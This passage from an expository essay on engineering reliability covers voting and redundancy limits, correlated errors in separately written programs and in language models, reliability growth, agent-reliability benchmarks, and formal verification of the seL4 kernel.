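(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For a model that is right 99 percent of the time, (1 − p)/p is 1/99, and the formula gives these results for the 20-disc puzzle:

| Required margin k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
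|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | less than 10⁻⁴⁶ | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the margin from three to four takes a third more votes and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task of a billion steps would need a margin of six.

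For the real run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, with a margin of three. About one answer in a thousand was wrong, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9 percent chance of a perfect run. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

Dividing the task into single moves was essential. If a model produces a thousand moves in one answer, two answers will rarely match in full, so collecting enough matching votes takes an enormous number of attempts. According to the paper's cost formula, if the model is 99 percent accurate per move, voting on blocks of a thousand moves costs about 23,000 times as much as voting on each move.

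The puzzle was favourable in several other ways, most of which Meyerson and colleagues point out. The prompt included the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. All the steps were of the same kind, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of discs grew. Each step had one right answer that the researchers knew in advance, so they could measure the model's error rate on a sample and choose the margin before paying for the full run. Few jobs outside a laboratory have all these features. When an engineer drafts the requirements for a braking controller, nobody can say how many steps the work has, and two good drafts would not match word for word.

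Even here, the errors were not independent. If they had been, and had been equally likely at every step, we would expect the first two votes to both be wrong on only one or two of the million steps. The researchers counted many more such steps when the system accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong around 10 percent of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. The system used in the final run discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, which removed some of the double errors. One step still needed 18 rounds, for no identifiable reason.

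The formula uses one value of p for every step. Suppose that on one step the model picks the right move only 40 percent of the time and the same wrong move the other 60 percent. A margin of three then gives the right move with probability 0.23, and a margin of ten with probability 0.02. If even one of the million steps is like this, adding votes makes a perfect run less likely.

### The floor under redundancy

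Suppose a control system has three channels, each of which fails with probability 10⁻⁴ in an hour of operation, and the system fails if two of them do. If the failures are independent, this happens with probability 3 × (10⁻⁴)², or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But the channels may share a power supply, sit in the same compartment when it floods, or have been miscalibrated by the same technician. Engineers often model these common-cause failures by assuming that a fixed fraction of each channel's failures affects every channel at once. The table uses a fraction of 5 percent.

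| Channels, with a majority vote | System failures per hour, all independent | System failures per hour, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹¹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first two extra channels make the system 20 times better, and all further channels together improve it by less than 1 percent. However many channels the owner buys, the chance of failure per hour can't fall below 5 percent of 10⁻⁴. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour with channels of this quality, at most one failure in 100,000 could be shared between channels.

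Once a system is near its floor, the owner should spend money on the shared causes rather than on more channels, since halving the shared causes halves the failure rate of the whole system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, list the usual measures for hardware: separate housings, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding from the environment. They consider it reasonable to assume that physical failures are independent when these measures are in place. Each measure has a finite cost, so such shared causes do not refute claim A. However, a seventh channel can simply be bought, while someone has to think of the flood before anyone can move the channels apart. The extra equipment also makes the system more complex, which can cause failures of its own.

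A recent proposal for language models shows how even a small share of common errors can limit the reliability gained by voting. Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents, published a design in which several models carry out each small task and the most common answer is used. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that five voters, each wrong 5 percent of the time, together have an error rate of 0.11 percent. With up to 13 voters, they claim 3.4 errors per million, the target of the Six Sigma method in manufacturing. The paper states its assumption that errors are independent and justifies it by the voters' different random seeds and sampling settings. Those settings change which answer a model produces on one attempt, but not what it learned in training. If just 5 percent of the errors were common to all the voters, the error rate could not fall below 5 percent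 of 5 percent, or 2,500 errors per million, more than 700 times the target.

### Programs written by separate teams

For identical copies of a program, the shared fraction is close to 100 percent, so voting among them does nothing. Dissimilar software, which EASA favours, is meant to reduce that fraction. In one form, *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the results. Engineers hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make different mistakes.

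In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of this idea. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The programs rarely failed, averaging 0.0007 failures per input according to Butler and Finelli. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, and on a few of them eight programs failed at once. They rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and later experiments by other researchers confirmed the result.

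The experiment started a long dispute. Supporters of N-version programming, among them Algirdas Avižienis, objected that the programmers were students working on a small problem, and that a stricter development process would have prevented many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had claimed only that their separately written programs did not fail independently, not that the method was useless. The critics may well be right that professionals would share fewer faults. But multiplying the failure rates of two programs is justified only if the shared fraction is almost zero, and evidence of a better process shows only that it is smaller.

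Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why separation is not enough. They let θ(x) stand for the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. Even if two teams work in complete isolation, the probability that both programs fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

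If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that one program's failure on an input is a sign that the input is difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

The second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose 99 percent of a train's braking decisions are on flat track, where every team's program works, and the other 1 percent are on hills, where one team in ten gets the calculation wrong. A single program then fails on an average of one decision in 1,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of three programs would fail on about three decisions in a million. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, the vote fails on about 280 in a million, because the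 failures are all concentrated on hills. Voting therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 3.6, rather than the factor of over 300 that independence would give.

More teams would still help in this example, since most programs handle hills correctly. But if six teams in ten forget that tracks can slope, a majority vote among three programs is wrong on 65 percent of hill decisions, and a vote among eleven is wrong on 75 percent. As teams are added, the system's error rate approaches the share of situations in which most teams are wrong.

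One remedy is to make the teams differ on purpose. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that inputs which are hard for one may be easy for the other. A covariance then replaces the variance in the model, and if it is negative, two programs fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, a train can measure its speed with both a sensor that counts wheel turns and a radar pointed at the track. The wheel sensor is wrong when the wheels slide on wet leaves, but the radar is not, although snow may cause it to give false readings. This is a good argument for using different methods and sensors, but nobody can calculate the benefit in advance, because the covariance is unknown until the two systems have run together for a long time.

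### Why testing cannot settle it

Butler and Finelli show that running the programs side by side and counting coincident failures works only for systems of modest reliability. In one of their examples, each of three versions fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and coincident failures occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance of seeing no coincident failure in a year of testing is about 92 percent. A manufacturer who took that clean record as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

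Longer tests don't solve the problem at the reliability levels that aviation requires. A system that votes two out of three fails whenever two versions fail together, so no pair can fail together more often than the system fails. If the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must fail together less often than that too. Measuring this directly takes as much testing as measuring the whole system, which is the testing the voting formula was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence for programs that fail fairly often, but can never prove it for programs that hardly ever fail.

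MAKER shows how a small test can miss correlated errors. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step had an error in both tests, which they took as a sign that errors were sufficiently independent. But if one answer in a thousand is wrong and errors are independent, the expected number of steps with errors in both tests is only 0.01. Even if such steps were a hundred times more common, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. The correlation showed up only in the full run of a million steps.

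This argument counts against claim B, that someone can demonstrate the result before the system enters service, but not against claim A. The three versions may be as reliable as the formula predicts, but an engineer who wants to rely on that needs a reason other than test results, such as physical separation for hardware, or a second channel so simple that it may contain no faults. Butler and Finelli find the arguments for independence between programs too weak to justify treating it as an axiom, since programming errors come from human reasoning and follow no known physical law.

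### Language models that make the same mistakes

Different companies build language models with different data and designs, much as separate teams write separate programs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much the models' errors differ. They compared every pair of 71 models on the questions that both got wrong, out of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, the pairs picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance.

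Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after allowing for company and design. One pair from two different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed. The trend with accuracy makes it harder to add reliability by combining the best models available. Eckhardt and Lee's account suggests that better models agree more partly because they no longer make the easy mistakes, and the ones they still make are on questions with an unusually tempting wrong answer. Shared training data is another likely reason.

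These correlations also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. A checker that makes the same mistake will approve it. When Kim and colleagues had strong models grade others without an answer key, each grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 newer models. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average model scored 74.6 percent, and if 15 models of that accuracy had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. But when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

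Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. This is true for someone who already knows which model is best, but too strong otherwise. The vote scored almost 10 percentage points higher than the average model and made about 38 percent fewer errors, so a lawyer who would otherwise have picked one of the 15 at random would have done better, on average, with the vote. The vote also gave the two weakest models, which scored below 60 percent, the same weight as the best. A smaller vote among the strongest models might have done better, though their mistakes probably overlap more.

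Other experiments found similar gains. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of small models on three sets of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge. A model that reasoned step by step and answered once averaged 48.6 percent correct. Sampling several answers from it and taking the most common one raised this to 53.2 percent. Systems in which several models exchanged arguments and then voted reached 56 to 57 percent. The error rate therefore fell from 51 percent to about 44, which is useful in a product but far short of the thirtyfold improvements in the table for independent computers. Littlewood and Strigini likewise conclude from the older experiments with separately written programs that diversity makes a system more reliable than a single version, but by much less than independence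 would imply.

A system can also examine disagreements between models instead of only counting votes. Yang and colleagues find the point where the models' lines of reasoning diverge and have another model judge which branch has better evidence. This was about three percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. On grade-school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, it recovered the right answer 65 percent of the time.

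At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, which leaves a lot of room for such a method. Every model was wrong on the other five. One of those five was about a resolution that the question referred to but did not include, so all 15 models lacked the same document, and no way of choosing among their answers could have supplied it.

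## Finding and removing faults, and why each gain costs more

When every copy of the braking software treats hills as flat, voting cannot help, and someone has to find and correct the mistake. Engineers usually run the program until it fails, trace the failure to its cause and fix the cause. As they repeat this, the program fails less often, an improvement they call *reliability growth*. The growth is fast at first and then slows, and hiring better testers does little to change that.

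### Common faults show themselves first

Suppose a new program has two faults. One causes a failure every ten hours on average, the other every 10,000 hours. Testers will probably find the first within a day, and repairing it removes 99.9 percent of the failures. Finding the second will take more than a year of continuous running on average, and repairing it removes only the remaining 0.1 percent.

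Littlewood and Strigini show the effect in test data from a command and control system. They used a growth model, a statistical method that estimates current reliability from the times between past failures. After every tenth failure, they compared the estimated mean time to the next failure with the total time spent on testing. These are some of their rows, with times in seconds:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Mean time to next failure | Test time ÷ mean time |
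|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 392.5 | 32.0 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490.4 | 41.9 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

From the first row to the last, test time rose 11.7 times and the mean time to failure rose 3.65 times. If the two follow a power law, test time grows as the mean time to failure raised to the power 1.9 (log 11.7 / log 3.65). Doubling the mean time to failure then takes about 3.7 times as much testing (2^1.9), and increasing it tenfold takes about 79 times as much.

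At the end of the table the program still failed about every 18 minutes. If each further doubling of the time between failures multiplied the testing by the same factor, reaching one failure in a billion hours would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ years, some 200,000 times the age of the universe. That figure isn't a serious forecast, since it extends a curve based on 90 failures across nine orders of magnitude. The factor was also falling, from about 4.6 between the 40th and 80th failures to about 3.2 between the 80th and 130th. Still, Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reports diminishing returns in every data set that his research centre had analysed.

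The best evidence for the explanation comes from a large collection of problem reports on IBM systems, which Adams published in 1984. He sorted the faults in nine products by how long a single user would take, on average, to encounter each one. The first two columns below give his estimates for one product, as reproduced by Littlewood. The last column is calculated from them, because a fault that appears ten times as often causes ten times as many failures.

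| Average time for one user to meet the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

A company that repaired every fault in the top row would remove a third of its faults but less than 1 percent of its failures. If it repaired only the faults in the bottom row, its failures would fall by more than 40 percent. The other eight products looked similar, with 31 to 34 percent of their faults in the rarest class.

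A single customer would never find a 5,000-year fault by waiting for it, but 5,000 customers together would meet it about once a year. Such a fault hardly matters on an office computer, but it might on an aircraft, because once in 5,000 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If it caused a catastrophic failure, the rate from this fault alone would be 23 times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### What the remaining faults can still do

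Reliability growth models extrapolate from past failures, and their predictions become less trustworthy the further ahead they go. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield put an upper bound on the future failure rate without extrapolating, using only the number of faults at the start and the time the program has run.

Take one fault that causes failures at a rate λ, and suppose that engineers repair it as soon as it shows itself. The probability that it has stayed hidden for a time t is e^(−λt). After time t, its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

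λ × e^(−λt)

A large λ makes the first factor large, but it makes the second tiny, since a frequent fault will almost certainly have appeared by then. A small λ means that the fault probably survives but does little harm. To find the worst case in between, set the derivative with respect to λ to zero:

(1 − λt) × e^(−λt) = 0, so λ = 1/t

Putting this value back gives a maximum of 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. Nobody needs to know how often the fault really occurs, because no value of λ can give a larger contribution. With N faults, the expected failure rate after time t is at most

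N / (e × t)

The result supports claim A. If a program has a finite number of faults, and engineers can repair each one they meet, enough running time brings the expected failure rate below any target. For ten faults and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the formula gives a required time of 10 / (e × 10⁻⁹), or about 3.7 billion hours. One computer would have to run for 420,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would need about 1,100 years.

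This is the time needed to guarantee the target in the worst case, where all ten faults have the most damaging rate. Real faults vary in frequency, as Adams's data show, which makes the program more reliable than in this worst case. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the fault rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too pessimistic. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they assume a particular spread of fault rates and get a less pessimistic bound. Dividing the time by four still leaves about 900 million hours for the ten faults.

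The bound also agrees reasonably well with experience. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. One generation of telephone exchanges sometimes did more than ten times better than its bound. These comparisons had an advantage, though, because Bishop and Bloomfield based the number of faults, N, on those that testing and use had already revealed. A manufacturer who applies the formula before a product enters service has to estimate N, for example from the length of the program.

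Under both the formula and the table of test data, each further nine takes a lot of running time. Under the formula, a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as much running, so the last nine takes about nine times as much as all the earlier ones together. An easier way to improve the bound is to start with fewer faults. Halving N halves the time needed, and Bishop and Bloomfield see this as a numerical justification for standards that require careful development and simple programs.

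### The twenty-third fault

Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation with a growth model, using data from an experiment in which researchers removed faults from six programs one at a time. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities. On that line, each repair divides the failure probability by about four.

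They then asked how many repairs the program would need before it was good enough for a flight computer whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Such a computer handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so it may fail on at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them. According to the line, the program reaches that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault causes a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so the testers would wait some 340,000 years for it to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

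The fitted line also assumes more progress per repair than the last three repairs in the data achieved. Each of those divided the failure probability by about 1.5, and at that rate the program would need around 65 more repairs instead of 17. The wait for the last one would still be hundreds of thousands of years, because it depends mainly on the target. Butler and Finelli's estimates fall to between 19 and 66 years for a slower computer that receives one input a minute and can be tested at a thousand times that rate.

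The example helps explain what is right in Karpathy's "march of nines" for self-driving cars, in which every nine takes the same work. On Butler and Finelli's line, each nine takes about 1.6 repairs, but the faults that need repair take ten times as long to appear with each new nine. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo gave him a perfect self-driving ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. One perfect ride is good evidence for the first nine but almost no evidence for the fifth. A company can offset the longer wait by putting ten times as many cars on the road for each nine, but it can do that only a few times because the roads can hold only so many cars.

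### Repairs that add faults

All of these calculations assume that repairs work. Littlewood describes a second system, whose engineers kept changing its software and hardware in response to several hundred failures over some 16,000 hours of use. Its failure rate fell steeply and then flattened at about one failure per hundred hours. He says nobody could tell from the curve whether the rate would eventually approach zero or settle at a level where the changes introduced new faults as fast as they removed old ones.

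Such a floor is easy to miss if one looks only at the total record. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes equipment that has some early failures, which soon stop, and a constant failure rate that persists. Suppose there are 50 early failures, and after that one failure every 100 hours. The average rate since the start falls from about 0.06 failures per hour after 1,000 hours to 0.015 after 10,000, so the equipment still seems to be improving, although its actual failure rate has been 0.01 per hour for most of that time.

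Adams's figures show how careful programmers must be when they repair rare faults. Suppose a programmer repairs a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average, and there is a 1 percent chance that the repair introduces a new fault of the most frequent kind, which causes one every 19 months. The repair removes 0.0002 failures a year and adds an expected 0.006, about 30 times as many. To break even, the programmer would have to introduce such a fault in fewer than one repair in 3,000. If a program has already run well for years, leaving a known rare fault alone can be sensible.

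Bishop and Bloomfield think faulty repairs matter little in the long run. A fault introduced by a repair at time c has the same bound as any other, except that its running time is counted from c, so at a later time t it can contribute at most 1/(e × (t − c)) to the failure rate. If one repair in five adds a new fault, the program in effect has 25 percent more faults than it started with, and the bound also rises by 25 percent. This holds as long as repairs add fewer faults than they remove.

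Someone deciding whether to use the program next week has to allow for a fault introduced by the last repair. If the program has run for only 1,000 hours since then, such a fault could contribute up to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, no matter how many million hours the program ran before. In the experiment with 31 faults, the one time to failure far below the bound came from a faulty correction. Littlewood considers this risk the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, even where the target is modest enough to test. Past failures give no evidence about the latest repair, and he sees no way to gain high confidence in it except to run the program for a long time without a failure.

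### What airlines achieved

Long effort can still greatly reduce risk. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of 39 in about half a century, halving roughly every nine years.

Many separate improvements contributed. Jet engines were more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. In the 1970s, airliners began carrying devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and later added devices that warn of nearby aircraft. Flight simulators let crews practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage in the air, and airlines trained junior pilots to speak up when a captain made a mistake. Investigators published the causes of accidents, so a crash in one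 country could lead to changes in all the others.

Progress in airline safety is uneven from year to year because a few crashes now determine the yearly death toll. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, counted 72 deaths on scheduled flights in 2023 and 296 in 2024. Over decades, though, the airline safety record is probably the best evidence that a rich industry can keep making a dangerous activity safer.

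At that pace, a tenfold reduction takes about thirty years, and the industry needed a great deal of flying to achieve it. Every flight is also a test, so rare causes of accidents appeared sooner as traffic grew. Many of the lessons came from crashes, and nobody would agree in advance to learn about a new technology that way. The record supports claim A much better than claim B, which requires proof before the system enters service.

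### The price of fewer errors in machine learning

A neural network has no line of code that a programmer can correct. Developers improve it mainly by training it on more data, or by making it larger and spending more computing power on training. Its error rate often falls as a power of the amount of data D:

error = k × D^(−α)

With an exponent of α, a developer needs 10^(1/α) times as much data to cut the error tenfold. That is ten times as much if α is 1 and a hundred times as much if α is 0.5. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu measured exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35 for translation, language, image and speech tasks. At 0.35, a tenfold cut takes about 720 times as much data. At 0.07, it takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much, which no developer could afford.

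The calculation behind Bishop and Bloomfield's bound suggests one reason why data have diminishing returns. If a self-driving car learned to handle each kind of situation the first time it occurred in the training data, its remaining errors would come from kinds it had never met. With N kinds, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind after D examples is at most about N/(e × D), which falls as 1/D (an exponent of 1). But roads keep producing new situations, such as a pedestrian carrying a mirror or a traffic light on the back of a lorry. If the list of rare situations has no end, the error can fall much more slowly than 1/D. Real networks also usually need more than one example of each kind. This simplified picture explains why the last errors take so much data to remove.

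An exponent describes one method of training, and a better method can lower the whole curve or make it steeper. Developers can also deliberately look for rare situations instead of collecting more data like what they already have. So a small exponent doesn't refute claim A, though it shows that buying more of the same data is often a poor way to improve safety and reliability.

### Are AI agents becoming more dependable?

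An AI agent is a language model that acts as well as answers, for example by searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. In further runs they rephrased the instructions, changed data formats or made some of the agent's tools fail.

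They used these runs to calculate twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out alike, and robustness is whether the agent still performs well when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often and how badly it breaks rules. Their overall score averages the first three groups but leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

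They found that the overall score improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The score rose moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, but they were hardly more consistent. Most models handled tool failures well, yet many did worse when someone merely rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

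These findings are easy to misread because Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from accuracy. In the ordinary engineering sense, an agent that completes more of its tasks is more reliable. Their measure of consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 both for a task the agent always completes and for one it always fails. If an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its score drops from 1 to 0, even though it has become more useful. The number of failures can therefore fall a lot while the score stays flat.

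They defend the score on the grounds that it gives users information that accuracy leaves out. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, its owner can find those tasks and give them to a person, but if it fails on a different tenth each day, the owner has to check everything. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that no current agent is close to perfect accuracy. This is a good reason to measure consistency, but the measurements come from two sets of tasks, each with one way of running the agent.

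In later tests, newer models' results varied from one attempt at a task to the next. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents expert-written programming tasks in code the agents had not seen before. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6 percent of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 23.4 percent. Opus succeeded at least once on 47 tasks, compared with Astra's 36, so it would be better for a user who can check several attempts. But Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, and Opus for only nine, so Astra would be better for a user who needs the same task done correctly every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions and found that results varied on between 18 and 46 percent of them, depending on the model.

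Difficult surroundings can make agents succeed less consistently or prevent them from completing a task at all. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made agents' tools fail at random, with error messages or delays in up to 60 percent of calls. The agents still completed almost as many tasks in at least one of three attempts, but far fewer in all three. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that had added hazards. The success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9 to 46.3 percent, mostly because of tasks that they no longer completed on any of four attempts. The results probably differ because an agent can get past a random tool failure by trying again, while a hazard built into the task is there every time.

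The most encouraging result comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models computing budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size for each task. Newer models usually made better use of the extra computing power, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably across repeated runs. In these cases, spending more while the agent works does make it more reliable. But some of the gains came when the test told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. A programmer with a good set of automatic checks can provide similar feedback, but nobody can give a braking controller on a hill that feedback and another try.

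### Small gains and long tasks

Diminishing returns on each step can still add up to a large gain over a whole task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made of many steps, where one mistake spoils the result. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then H steps all go right with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

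H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance that a step is right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the feasible task ten times longer, though the gain is less than one percentage point. Someone who pays for finished work could therefore value the later nines at least as much as the earlier ones, even if each costs more than the last.

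Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a task that needed no planning. Each model received a list of words with a number for each, and had to keep a running total as words came in. Nearly all the models they first tried, which answered without reasoning, got the first step right almost every time, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of a correct total after 15 steps. Their accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Larger models lasted longer but still had this weakness, while models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5, for example, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

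The formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake and that all steps are equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only a few decisions in a long text carry most of the risk, so success should fall more slowly with length than the formula implies. They base this on other people's experiments and have not measured their two error rates together on any test.

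The research organisation METR measures long tasks more directly. A model's 50 percent *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that this horizon was doubling every seven months, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If a model makes errors at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling the horizon means halving that rate. Cutting the rate tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, or about ten months at the faster pace. Airlines took thirty years to make the same proportional gain, though they started from a far lower level of risk.

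Succeeding on half of all attempts is a very low standard for anything dangerous, so METR also reports an 80 percent horizon. If the error rate were constant, this would be about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon. METR's original 2025 study found that it was only about a fifth as long, so models fail on short tasks more often than their success on long ones would suggest. One likely reason is that some tasks, however short, require something the model cannot do. If 1 percent of one-minute tasks are like that, the model's 99.9 percent horizon is less than a minute, even if it can complete half of all tasks that take a person a week.

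## Proving that faults are absent

Testers may wait years for a rare fault to appear. A mathematical proof about a program avoids that wait because it covers an input that occurs once in a thousand years as easily as one that occurs every second.

A program is meant to return the larger of two 32-bit numbers, a and b. It returns a if a is greater than b, and otherwise it returns b. Testing every pair would take centuries, but a proof needs only two cases, which together cover every pair. If a is greater than b, the program returns a, which is right. If a is not greater than b, then b is at least as large as a, and the program returns b, which is also right.

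*Formal verification* means proving that a program meets a *formal specification*, a mathematical description of its required behaviour. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on the failure rate is proportional to the number of faults, so if a proof shows that there are none, the bound is zero from the first hour. The cost of the proof depends on the program's size and complexity, so it is the same whether the owner wants a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁴. The proof rules out only faults that make the program depart from its specification.

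### A kernel that matches its specification

An operating-system *kernel* is the program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. A single fault in it can do any amount of damage, because no other software can contain the effects. The kernel seL4 is unusually small. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that developed it, counts 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C. The original proof covered 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code it covered.

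Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain the method in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. The team described the kernel at three levels of detail: an abstract specification of what each operation must do, a design that adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code that runs. They proved that the design can do nothing the specification forbids and that the C code can do nothing the design forbids, so the C code never departs from the specification. Most of the work on the design went into *invariants*, statements that hold before and after every operation, for example that a reference always points to an existing object of the right type. People wrote the proofs, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

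| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design meets the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code meets the design | 3 |

The verification took about nine times as much work as developing the kernel. Since the tools now exist, Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar kernel would take eight person-years, or $127 per line of code instead of seL4's $362. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a high grade of security certification that requires less than their proof provides. The comparison favours their own method, and the $127 is a forecast, but even the $362 they spent is well below the rule of thumb.

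Before work on the C proof began in earnest, student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design, and some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The kernel had seen only light use by then, so longer testing would have found more of these defects, but probably not all.

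The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. This is the project's own account, but the project also reports defects in every kind of code and assumption that the proof left out, including the code that starts the kernel and assumptions about the hardware. The unverified parts are a rough comparison group because they belong to the same kernel and project. They had some defects, though fewer than ordinary software.

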